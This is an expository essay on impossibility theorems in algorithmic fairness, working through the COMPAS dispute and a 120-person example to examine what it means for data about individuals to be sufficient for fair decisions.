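# Negative results in algorithmic fairness and the assumption that the data about individuals are sufficient

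## The fairness criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether procedures that sort or score people from recorded data treat individuals and social groups fairly. Lenders use such procedures to decide who gets credit, doctors to estimate the chance of a disease, and courts to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend. Over roughly the past fifteen years, researchers have proposed many exact conditions that a fair procedure might have to meet. Much of what they have proved about these conditions is negative. Some results show that no procedure can meet certain conditions together, and others show that a hoped-for guarantee does not hold.

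Some of these theorems assume that the data about each person are good enough for fair decisions. The papers that prove them present this generous assumption as a strength, because if fairness is impossible even with good data, it must also be impossible with the poorer data that real institutions have. That inference holds for some meanings of "good enough" but not for others, so exact definitions are necessary, starting with the definition of fairness itself.

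### Scores, features and groups

A classifier is a procedure that sorts people into classes. The simplest kind has two classes, people likely to have some outcome (such as a re-arrest, an unpaid loan or a disease) and people unlikely to have it. Many procedures instead produce a score that rises with the likelihood of the outcome, and whoever uses the score picks a cutoff. People above the cutoff get a positive decision, which means, as in medicine, that they are classified as likely to have the outcome. A positive decision is bad for a defendant if the outcome is re-arrest, but good for a job applicant if the outcome is doing well in the job.

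The procedure uses only a person's features, which are the recorded facts about them. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that COMPAS, a scoring tool widely used in American courts, draws on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and others from criminal records. Together, a person's features make up their representation, which *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) writes as a feature vector, a list of everything on record about them. People with the same vector may differ in many ways, but the procedure cannot tell them apart.

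The risk for a feature vector is the share of people with that vector who have the outcome. If the risk is 0.8, eight out of every ten such people have the outcome, but nothing in the record shows which eight. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the exact risk for every vector is known, which is not true for any real lender or court.

Each person also belongs to a group, such as a race or a sex, and the worry is that the procedure treats one group worse than another. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. Most of the problems arise because base rates differ between groups.

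### The criteria on 120 people

Take two groups of 60 people each, and suppose the records distinguish only two kinds of person. Of people with one kind of record 80% have the outcome, and of people with the other kind 20% do, whichever group they belong to. Group 1 has 30 people at risk 0.8 and 30 at risk 0.2. Group 2 has 10 at risk 0.8 and 50 at risk 0.2. The procedure scores everyone at their true risk. If the outcomes fall exactly in line with the risks, the numbers are these:

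| | Score 0.8, outcome | Score 0.8, no outcome | Score 0.2, outcome | Score 0.2, no outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 30 of 60 (0.5) |
| Group 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 18 of 60 (0.3) |

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, a share s of the people who get score s have the outcome. The example meets this requirement, since 24 of 30 people in group 1 and 8 of 10 in group 2 have the outcome at a score of 0.8, and 6 of 30 and 10 of 50 have it at 0.2. Kleinberg and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting calibration. If a score of 0.8 went with an 80% rate in one group and a 60% rate in the other, anyone using it to make decisions would have an incentive to consider the person's group as well as the score.

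*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses "calibration" for the weaker condition that, at each score, the same share of each group has the outcome, even if that share differs from the score. This condition still holds if the two scores are relabeled "low" and "high". It is the version that suits COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

Two other criteria compare the scores of people with the same outcome across groups. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it. The example fails both. The average score of people with the outcome is (24 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) / 30, or 0.68, in group 1 and (8 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 18, or 0.467, in group 2. For people without the outcome, the averages are 0.32 and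 0.229. People without the outcome therefore get higher scores on average in group 1 than in group 2, even though such people, as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The difference arises without any tampering, because group 1 has more people at 0.8 and some of them turn out not to have the outcome.

Equal error rates are the counterpart of balance for yes/no decisions. Suppose the user of the score flags everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody who scores 0.2. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged, which is 6 of 30 (20%) in group 1 and 2 of 42 (4.8%) in group 2. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are not flagged, and it is higher in group 2, at 10 of 18 (56%) against 6 of 30 (20%) in group 1. If a flag means detention, group 1 has more of the wrongful detentions and group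 2 has more of the undeserved releases.

Predictive parity requires that, among the people flagged, the same share in each group have the outcome. It holds here at 80%, although the false positive rates differ. The false positive rate divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone without the outcome, rather than by everyone flagged. The 2 people wrongly flagged in group 2 are a fifth of the 10 flagged, just as the 6 in group 1 are a fifth of 30. But those 2 are only about 5% of the 42 people in group 2 who do not have the outcome.

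Chouldechova points out that calibration does not always imply predictive parity. If the cutoff is below 0.2, all 120 people are flagged, and the share of flagged people with the outcome is 50% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, even though the scores are as well calibrated as before.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate, regardless of the actual outcomes. The example is far from meeting this criterion when the cutoff is again between 0.2 and 0.8, because the cutoff flags half of group 1 and a sixth of group 2. Chouldechova thinks the criterion suits hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predicting crime.

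All of these compare groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from pairs of people instead. Their framework needs a similarity metric, a function that gives any two people a distance between 0 (alike for the task at hand) and 1 (as different as can be). Individual fairness then requires that the two people's chances of any outcome of the procedure differ by no more than that distance. For a yes/no decision the requirement comes to

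|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y),

where P(x) is the chance that person x gets a positive decision and d(x, y) is the distance between x and y. The procedure may use a lottery, which is why the condition speaks of chances.

Suppose the distance between two of the 120 people is the difference in their risks, so that someone at 0.8 and someone at 0.2 are 0.6 apart. The rule that flags everyone at 0.8 and nobody at 0.2 violates the condition, because their chances of being flagged differ by 1. A lottery that flags people with a probability equal to their score satisfies it, because the chances differ by exactly 0.6. Any rule that gives everybody the same chance also satisfies it, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful rule among those that do. They acknowledge that defining the metric is the hard part. Ideally it would measure how similar people truly are, but they expect that in practice it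 will be society's best approximation, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation propose.

### What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). To check it for racial bias, ProPublica obtained the scores that the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, gave people in 2013 and 2014, kept the people scored before trial, and matched them to later court records. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's account of its method, counts a person as a reoffender if they were arrested again within two years, which is not quite the same as committing a new crime. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated both medium and high as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says supervision agencies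 are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

Two years of follow-up were available for 7,214 people, among them 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. ProPublica's counts for these two groups give the following rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
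| Rated low risk, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than black ones to have been labeled low risk. Morgan and Pass (2017), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, observe that the disparity remains among people who did not reoffend, so it is more than a difference in average scores, which different base rates might explain. It also remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, not medium ones, as higher risk. The false positive rates then fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

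Northpointe defended COMPAS by appealing to predictive parity. About six in ten defendants rated higher risk were arrested again, whether they were black or white, so the rating was about equally predictive for both groups. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, the company said the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. *Response to ProPublica*, a summary of the reply on the website of equivant (Northpointe's present name), criticizes ProPublica for choosing statistics that ignore the difference in base rates.

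Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers working independently of Northpointe, came to a similar view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They reanalysed ProPublica's data and found re-arrest rates of 29% for white and 35% for black defendants rated low, 53% and 56% for those rated medium, and 73% and 75% for those rated high. These rates are close to calibration in Chouldechova's sense, and the remaining differences mean that the ratings slightly understated black defendants' risk. The researchers also objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, whereas ProPublica's sample consisted of people awaiting trial. This objection has some force against Broward County, which used the scales on people awaiting trial, but less against ProPublica's finding, which concerns the tool as the county used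 it.

ProPublica accepted Northpointe's point about base rates but argued that it was incomplete. It said that a judge needs to know how far to trust a label, while a defendant who will not reoffend is concerned with the chance of getting the wrong one. The counts support both descriptions and roughly follow the pattern in the example of the 120 people. The tool wrongly rated 805 black and 349 white defendants as higher risk. These were 37% of the black defendants and 41% of the white defendants rated higher risk, but 45% of the black defendants and 23% of the white defendants who had no new arrest.

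ProPublica also argued that COMPAS rated too many black defendants as higher risk (59%, when 51% had a new arrest) and too few white defendants (35%, when 39% did). But the choice of cutoff alone can produce such a mismatch, so it does not necessarily mean the scores are faulty. In the example, where every score equals the true risk, the cutoff flags 30 people in group 1, the same number as have the outcome, but only 10 in group 2, where 18 have it.

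*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year file mistakenly included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall re-arrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore probably too high, and so are the shares of higher-risk defendants who reoffended. The error rates change little, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A false positive rate counts only people who had no new arrest, so the extra reoffenders do not affect it, and a false negative rate changes only if the extra reoffenders scored differently from the other reoffenders.

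Both sides had their central figures right but disagreed about which figures measure fairness. Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, soon proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both sides' criteria when base rates differ between groups.

The standards that Flores and colleagues appealed to come from educational and psychological testing, where researchers had much the same argument about fifty years earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace that argument to the aftermath of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed selecting from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed, which is in effect the comparison ProPublica made between 59% and 51%. Richard Darlington proved in the same year that Thorndike's definition conflicts with an older one, based on accurate prediction for each group, unless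 the test predicts perfectly or success is uncorrelated with group. In *Bias in Selection*, a report from the early 1970s, Nancy Cole compared six definitions that often led to different conclusions about the same case. She preferred equal chances of selection for those who would succeed, which is one of the two conditions for equal error rates. Interest faded after 1976 without researchers reaching agreement, and Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, describe the debate as still unresolved.

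### What a negative result is

An audit like ProPublica's can show that one tool in one county failed one criterion, but not whether a better tool would have passed. A negative result is a theorem that settles this kind of question by showing that, under stated assumptions, something people want is impossible or not guaranteed.

The example of the 120 people shows that a procedure can score everybody at their true risk, with no prejudice in the calculation, and still make errors at different rates in the two groups. This one counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee that such a procedure will make errors equally often in both.

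Each fairness criterion is easy to meet on its own. A rule that flags nobody has equal error rates (no false positives and 100% false negatives in both groups) and satisfies demographic parity, though it is useless. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues concerns a combination of criteria. Because an impossibility proof has to cover every possible procedure, the theorem applies to any method of turning features into scores, including a human judge's. It still has to specify what information the method has, in this case a set of features for each person and the exact risk associated with those features. Other negative results make different assumptions about the data, and how widely each result applies depends on its assumptions.

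## What it means for data about a person to be sufficient

Papers that assume good data often do so in a sentence or two. Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), in *Abstracting Fairness*, represent each person by a list of attributes and call it a "fascinating topic" whether such a representation is sufficient for fair classification. They assume that it is, which they say only strengthens their contribution, but they do not define "sufficient". Other authors make assumptions that sound much the same but require different things, and a representation can be sufficient in at least five ways:

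| Property | What it requires | Do the records of the 120 people have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating | The records distinguish everyone whom fairness requires a procedure to distinguish | Depends on what fairness requires |
| Known risk | The exact risk for each feature vector is available, and it is the same in both groups | Yes |
| Perfect prediction | All people with the same vector have the same outcome | No, every risk is 0.8 or 0.2 |
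| Faithful | People differ in the records as much as they differ in the qualities that ought to matter | The example leaves this open |
| Screened | The records keep what the task needs but give no clue to a person's group | No, three in four people with the riskier record are in group 1 |

### Telling people apart

A representation is separating if at least one truly fair classifier gives the same decision to all people with the same vector. A procedure could then apply that classifier using only the records. Suppose fairness requires a court to detain everyone who would reoffend and nobody else. The records of the 120 people are not separating by this standard, because the 30 people in group 1 at risk 0.8 include 6 who would not reoffend, and the court cannot distinguish them from the other 24. If fairness requires only that the court treat riskier people differently from less risky ones,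 the same records are separating.

Some standards of fairness require very little of the data. Individual fairness, for example, never requires treating people differently, so a rule that gives everyone the same chance satisfies it even if the records are blank. Records can fail to be separating only if some people ought to get different decisions.

*Abstracting Fairness* secures the property by assuming that each vector belongs to only one person. Every classifier, including the truly fair ones, is then a rule about vectors. Serial numbers would also satisfy this assumption. If the court had only a number on file for each of the 120 people, a fair classification would exist as a list of numbers to flag, but nobody could work out that list from the files. In the paper, the knowledge of what is fair comes from an imagined expert, called an oracle, who can recognise a fair classifier. The assumption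 about the data ensures only that the expert's verdicts can be stated in terms of the records.

### Known risk

Kleinberg and colleagues make a different assumption. Besides taking the exact risk p(σ) of each feature vector σ as known, they require it to be the same in both groups:

P(outcome | σ, group 1) = P(outcome | σ, group 2) = p(σ).

Anyone who has seen the vector therefore learns nothing more about the outcome from the person's group.

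Real records often violate this second requirement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) compares men and women in Broward County who had the same COMPAS score, which does not take gender into account. Among those who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. If the score is the only data on record, gender therefore adds a good deal of information about a person's chance of reoffending.

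Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless say that the requirement loses no generality, because the features may include the group. Whenever the group adds information, one can split each vector σ into σ(1) for members of group 1 and σ(2) for members of group 2. "Seven, woman" and "seven, man" become separate vectors with separate risks, and gender adds no further information. A procedure can still ignore the new entry and score both vectors alike, so every procedure possible with the old records is possible with the new ones. A proof that no procedure succeeds with the new records therefore also covers the old ones.

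Risk can be known even when the records contain little information. Suppose the court deletes everything from the 120 files except the person's group. The risk is then 0.5 for everyone in group 1 and 0.3 for everyone in group 2. Both figures are exact, and knowing the group adds nothing because the record already contains it. These files fully meet the assumption, but they would not help a judge choose between two members of the same group.

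### How a risk depends on the features

A risk of 0.8 describes the people who share a certain record, so it can change when the record changes. Suppose the court starts recording whether each person has missed an earlier hearing, and half of the people at 0.8 in each group have missed one. All 20 of them (15 in group 1 and 5 in group 2) have the outcome. Of the other 20, 12 have it (9 in group 1 and 3 in group 2). People who all had a risk of 0.8 now have a risk of either 1.0 or 0.6, although nothing about them has changed. The figure of 0.8 is still the correct share for the shorter record.

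The average risk in group 1 is 0.5 before and after the change. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* explains, a group's average risk equals its base rate, whichever features the risks are based on. The features determine only how the risks are spread around that average. Most risks lie towards 0 or 1 when the features are informative, and close to the average when they are not.

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, illustrate it with the chance that a woman called Alice will die within 12 months. A forecaster can take a class of people that includes Alice and report the share who died within 12 months, but Alice belongs to many classes, and the share differs from one to another.

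Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to fairness with an invented population of eight equal-sized groups, one for each combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. Everyone has a risk score of 8. The outcome occurs in 80% of the black people, 80% of the white people and 80% of each age group, but in 92.5% of the men and only 67.5% of the women. Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a risk of 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Hu concludes that calibration by race does not show that a score means the same thing for every individual. The example also shows a limit to what known risk guarantees, because sex may add a lot to a record even when race adds nothing.

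In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid sees little evidence that the share of people with a given record who have the outcome approaches a limit as the record becomes more detailed. He calls such a limit the "deep" risk. With each added detail, fewer people match the record, until only the person in question is left and the share can only be 0 or 1.

If every vector belongs to one person, as in *Abstracting Fairness*, and a risk is a share of the people with a given vector, as Kleinberg and colleagues define it, then every risk is 0 or 1. Combining the two assumptions while keeping risks like 0.8 requires treating a risk as something other than a share, perhaps as an individual's chance. Dawid examines several ways of deriving such a chance from group frequencies but reaches no conclusive answer.

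Prediction is perfect when every risk is 0 or 1. This does not require a separate vector for each person, since two vectors are enough if everyone with the outcome has one and everyone without it has the other. Perfect prediction can also be useless in practice, because a file detailed enough to single out each past defendant determines all their outcomes but does not help predict the next defendant's.

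Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group, because one can always treat the people an imperfect predictor got wrong as a group. In the example of the 120 people, the 8 who scored 0.8 and did not have the outcome form such a group. Kleinberg and colleagues treat perfect prediction as one of the exceptional cases in which their criteria are compatible. More features can still help when they don't make prediction perfect. In experiments reported in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the combined violation of calibration and balance fell fairly steadily as models received more features.

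### Whether the records describe what matters

Known risk and perfect prediction are both defined in terms of the recorded outcome, whether or not it measures what the decision-maker cares about. Suppose a firm wants to hire able people and measures success by supervisors' ratings, but the supervisors give good ratings to graduates of their own college and to no one else. An applicant's college then predicts the rating perfectly but may reveal nothing about the applicant's ability.

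Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe this kind of gap as a mismatch between a construct, a quality nobody can observe directly, and the way people measure it. The risk of reoffending is such a construct, and COMPAS measures it by new arrests within two years. The measurement error can differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by a larger amount.

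Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, build a theory of fairness around this gap. It involves three spaces, each a collection of points with distances between them:

- The construct space contains people as they really are in the qualities that the decision should depend on, such as a college applicant's grit. Its distances correctly reflect how similar people are for the task.
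- The observed space contains the records, such as each applicant's score on a survey about grit.
- The decision space contains the possible results, such as admission and rejection, or a prediction of how well the applicant will do.

An observation process produces records about people, and a mechanism uses those records to make decisions. Fairness applies to the two steps together, and requires that people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Nobody can check this directly because the construct space cannot be observed, so any guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about that space.

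Friedler and colleagues discuss two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" holds that the records preserve the true distances almost exactly. For every pair of people x and y,

|d(x, y) − d̂(x, y)| ≤ δ,

where d is the true distance between them, d̂ is the distance between their records, and δ is a small number such as 0.01. A representation is faithful if it satisfies this condition. "We're all equal" holds that the groups have almost the same distribution of qualities in the construct space, and it makes no claim about the records. It also has a second reading, on which the groups may differ at present, but for reasons outside their members' control that the decision ought to disregard.

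The two assumptions can both be true, but only if the groups also look alike in the records. They conflict when the records show a difference, as the re-arrest figures from Broward County do. The first assumption implies that the difference is real, and the second that it comes from the measurement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example of how measurement could produce such a difference. If members of one group are much more likely to be arrested for the same crime, recorded reoffending will differ even where actual reoffending does not. The records alone cannot show which assumption is correct.

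What a mechanism can guarantee depends on whether we assume that the records are accurate or that the groups are truly equal. An individual fairness mechanism keeps the distances between decisions close to the distances between records. If the records are accurate to within δ and the mechanism to within δ′, the decisions are fair in the sense that two people who are truly ε apart get decisions at most ε + δ + δ′ apart. A group fairness mechanism gives every group nearly the same distribution of decisions, as demographic parity does. If the groups are truly equal, it guarantees what Friedler and colleagues call non-discrimination, which means that the process leading from people to decisions does not move the groups apart or together by much more than it moves people within each group. This holds whatever the records look like, because the groups are close together in both the construct space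 and the decisions.

Each mechanism can go wrong under the other assumption, as the example of the 120 people shows. Suppose the court flags half of each group. In group 1, it flags the 30 people at risk 0.8. In group 2, it has to flag the 10 people at 0.8 and 20 of the 50 at 0.2, even though it flags nobody in group 1 with the same record as those 20. If the records are faithful, this is unfair to the 20.

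Now suppose that the police overlooked many offences in group 2, and that 20 of its 50 apparently low-risk members are as risky as the people at 0.8. A mechanism that follows the records flags 30 people in group 1 and 10 in group 2, although the groups are equally risky. Flagging half of each group corrects the totals, but the court cannot tell which 20 of the 50 to flag, so it will flag many of the wrong people. Friedler and colleagues therefore promise only non-discrimination here. They hold that no mechanism can guarantee fairness to individuals when the observation process distorts distances between groups more than distances within them.

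They also argue that faithful records are not enough if decisions are discrete, such as yes and no, and the mechanism uses more than one of them. Any series of similar applicants that leads from a rejected applicant to an admitted one must include two near neighbours with opposite results. The argument holds only if people are close enough together to form such a series. The 120 people are of two kinds, 0.6 apart, so a yes/no rule can separate the kinds without dividing any neighbours. A mechanism that assigns scores or probabilities avoids the problem.

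### Hiding the group

Some researchers try to make data fit for fair use by changing how the data are represented, an approach called fair representation learning. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes its aim as keeping as much task-relevant information as possible while removing information about protected attributes such as race or sex. The approach dates from 2013. According to *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023), its first proponents set out to encode the data as well as possible while obscuring people's group membership. In principle, the data's owner could then share the encoded version without worrying about how others would use it.

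A representation hides the group completely if every vector is equally common in both groups. How much useful information it can keep depends on the base rates. To hide the group in the example, one could relabel a random 20 of the 50 low-risk records in group 2 as high-risk, so that each group has 30 records of each kind. About 4 of the 20 relabeled people have the outcome. Of the 30 people now labeled high-risk in each group, 24 in group 1 (80%) have the outcome, but only about 12 in group 2 (40%). The label no longer reveals the group, but anyone who learns the group from another source can predict the outcome much better than from the label alone.

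When base rates differ between groups, no method can produce a completely screened representation in which group membership adds no information about risk. If every vector were equally common in both groups and carried the same risk in both, the base rates would be equal. For the same reason, a completely screened representation cannot allow perfect prediction. Splitting the vectors by group would make group membership add nothing further, but it would also put back the information that the screening removed.

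Whether screening makes the records more faithful depends on how the groups really compare. If an exam understates the ability of everyone in group 2 by 100 points, replacing each score with the person's rank within their own group hides the group and cancels the error. The ranks are a better guide to ability than the scores if the groups are equally able. Otherwise, the ranks introduce a new error, because the best person in a weaker group gets the same rank as the best person in a stronger one. Friedler and colleagues accordingly interpret methods that alter the input data as attempts to reconstruct the construct space on the assumption that all groups are equal.

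### Which properties imply which

Two of the five properties each imply another. Perfect prediction implies known risk, provided that the outcome for each vector is available, because group membership adds no information once the vector determines the outcome. Faithful records are also separating, unless fairness depends on differences smaller than δ. Two people with the same vector are at distance zero in the records, so their true distance is at most δ, which means they are nearly alike in the qualities that matter.

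The converse of each implication is false. The risk for each of the 120 people's records is known, but nobody's outcome can be determined from their record. Records can also be separating without being faithful, as with the exam that scores group 2 100 points too low. If the file contains both the score and the group, anyone who knows about the error can add the points back and rank everyone correctly, but the uncorrected distances in the file are still wrong.

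Records can predict an outcome perfectly without being separating. Two defendants may both be certain to be arrested again, one for shoplifting and the other for assault. A record that shows only that each will be re-arrested predicts the outcome perfectly, but it gives no basis for treating the two differently. Faithful records, in turn, may not allow perfect prediction. A lender might know exactly how careful and solvent each borrower is, and some of the best borrowers would still lose their jobs and default.

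## Why a generous assumption can strengthen a negative result

Dwork and colleagues say that assuming a sufficient representation strengthens *Abstracting Fairness* because the work "may be viewed as negative results". In a footnote, Kleinberg and colleagues call the case of unknown risks important, but likewise say that their limits are "only stronger because they apply even to the case of known" risks.

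Neither paper spells out the reasoning, which is an a fortiori argument that if something is impossible with good data, it should be all the more impossible with poor data. This argument depends on two premises, each of which can be false.

### From richer records to poorer ones

The argument has two premises. The first is that whatever a procedure can do with poorer records, some procedure can also do with richer ones by ignoring the extra information. The second is that whether a set of decisions meets the criterion depends only on things that the extra information does not change, such as each person's decision, outcome and group.

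Let r(x) be the richer record of person x, and suppose that the poorer record is f(r(x)), where f removes the extra information. A procedure g for the poorer records gives x the decision g(f(r(x))). Anyone with the richer records can make the same decisions by applying f and then g. If the facts are fixed, this combined procedure meets the criterion whenever g does. So if no procedure meets the criterion with the richer records, none meets it with the poorer ones.

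If the files on the 120 people show each person's group and which of the two kinds of record they have, no score based on the files is both calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies. Deleting the kind of record removes the individual risks. If the court also deletes the group, the files are blank, and the natural score for everyone is the overall share with the outcome, 48 of 120 or 0.4. This score is balanced, because everybody has the same one, but it is not calibrated within groups, because 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have the outcome. If the court keeps the group on file, a calibrated score must be 0.5 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2. This score is not balanced, because the groups' average scores differ by 0.2, both among people with the outcome and among people without it.

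The fuller files do not improve every figure. When the court scores everyone at their true risk, the gap between the groups falls to 0.09 for people without the outcome but rises slightly, to 0.21, for people with it. The court's freedom to ignore the extra information means only that it can still use the old scores of 0.5 and 0.3.

The statistician David Blackwell worked out a general version of this premise in the early 1950s. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in Blackwell's sense, one source of data is more informative than another if every expected loss achievable with the second is also achievable with the first. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when a random transformation can turn the first source into the second. The premise therefore covers noisy records as well as incomplete ones, because a court with accurate files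 could add the errors itself, as long as the errors do not depend on anything missing from its files.

### When nobody can ignore the extra data

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) calls the freedom to ignore information "optional ignorance" and makes it an explicit condition of its theory. Many machine learning models satisfy this condition because they can give an input zero weight. Institutions do not always have the same freedom. If a statute requires a court to count every recorded conviction against a defendant, the court can no longer apply the rule it used before once the convictions are on file, even if that rule was fairer.

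A ban on using certain data usually doesn't affect the argument. A lender that may not consider an applicant's sex has fewer rules to choose from, and a proof that no rule works still applies to those that remain. A ban undermines the argument only if having the extra data makes a previously lawful rule unlawful. For example, if the law forbids using any feature the lender knows to be a stand-in for race, recording race may reveal that postcode is one, and the lender can then no longer use its postcode rule.

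Who picks the procedure also matters. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, distinguish three kinds of user. A fairness-driven user looks for a rule that is both fair and reasonably accurate, and they prove that adding a feature never takes such a rule away. An accuracy-driven user picks the most accurate rule, fair or not. For this user, they prove that a feature from a broad class can reduce unfairness when added to one set of features and increase it when added to another. A malicious user wants to discriminate, and extra features can only help them do so. Even two features that are harmless separately may let this user discriminate when combined. Suppose each file contains two random digits, which match for everyone in group 1 and differ for everyone in group 2. Neither digit alone reveals anything about the group, but with both,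 the user can flag all of group 1 and nobody in group 2.

For the 120 people, a court that aims for accuracy can produce equal or unequal error rates, depending on its data. Fewer than half of the people have the outcome, so if the files are blank, the most accurate yes/no rule flags nobody and the error rates are equal. Once the files show the two kinds of record, the most accurate rule flags everyone at 0.8, which makes the error rates unequal. Data good enough for perfect prediction would make them equal again, at zero. A court that cared only about equal error rates could flag nobody in all three cases.

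Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study a regulator who controls the inputs to an algorithm that someone else chooses. The regulator might be a policymaker who wants equally accurate care for all groups, while the healthcare provider wants only as many correct diagnoses as possible. Liang, Lu and Mu note that group identity is an improvement in Blackwell's sense for a designer who also chooses the algorithm, but that it need not help one who controls only the inputs. Such a regulator may do best to withhold an input altogether. For example, if a college may not use applicants' group identity, some regulators would do best to exclude test scores too. The a fortiori argument therefore supports claims about what some procedure could achieve, such as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, but not predictions about what a user with other goals will do.

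Limited computing power causes a different problem. Xu and colleagues point out that in classical information theory an encrypted message carries the same information as its plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work out one from the other. An ordinary reader can use only the plain text. Similarly, a clerk's summary may be more useful to a court than the raw files, although everything in it comes from them. A proof that no fast procedure can be fair with the raw files would therefore not extend to the summary. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every way of turning features into scores, however long the computation takes.

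### When the criterion changes with the record

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the prediction. Calibration, balance, equal error rates, predictive parity and demographic parity are all oblivious, so adding features does not change what these criteria require of a given set of decisions. But individual fairness depends on the distances between people, and a richer record changes those distances if they are computed from the features.

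If the distance between two people is the difference in their risk, the lottery that flags each of the 120 people with a probability equal to their score is individually fair. The court then collects more detail and finds that 20 of the 40 people at 0.8 have a risk of 0.6, as in the example of the missed hearings, and so do 20 of the 80 people at 0.2. The distance between these two sets of 20 people is now zero, but the old lottery flags one set with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If the court ignored the new detail, it would make the same decisions as before but would now violate individual fairness.

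Requirements that are impossible to meet with richer records can then be possible to meet with poorer ones. Suppose the law also requires that anyone with the riskier of the two original kinds of record have a probability of being flagged at least 0.6 higher than anyone with the other kind. The lottery satisfies both requirements with the original records. No method can satisfy both with the more detailed records, because people at distance zero must have the same chance of being flagged. The a fortiori argument works again if a regulator fixes the distances between people in advance, regardless of what their records contain.

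### When the assumption offers a way out

Even if both premises hold, the impossibility must also be true for the richer records, and it may not be if those records are assumed to be the best imaginable. If the court could tell exactly who would reoffend, it could give those people a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. These scores are calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes, so there is no impossibility to extend to courts with poorer records.

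Known risk is a safer assumption because it allows risks anywhere between 0 and 1. When base rates differ, the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe holds even if the risks are known, unless the data allow perfect prediction. It is therefore wrong to say that the criteria conflict however good the data are.

### Helping the procedure and narrowing the cases

Kleinberg and colleagues also write that their results "have more power when the underlying model of the input is more general". This is consistent with their footnote, in which an extra assumption makes the results stronger, because that assumption is about what the procedure has to work with. In every population, some share of the people with each feature vector have the outcome, whether or not anybody knows that share, so assuming that the procedure knows it excludes no population. By contrast, assuming that a person's group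 adds nothing to their features does exclude some populations.

An assumption that only excludes cases weakens a universal claim. "No score works for any population" implies "no score works for any population with known risks of 0.8 and 0.2", but the reverse does not hold. Authors can sometimes restore the general claim with a reduction, which turns each excluded case into one that the theorem covers. Kleinberg and colleagues do this when they split each feature vector by group. Lechner and colleagues consider only two groups and point out that the same impossibilities follow for more complex settings. A rule that is fair among five groups must also be fair between any two of them. Without a reduction, a theorem applies only where its assumption is true, so a conflict proved only for faithful records might not hold for unfaithful ones.

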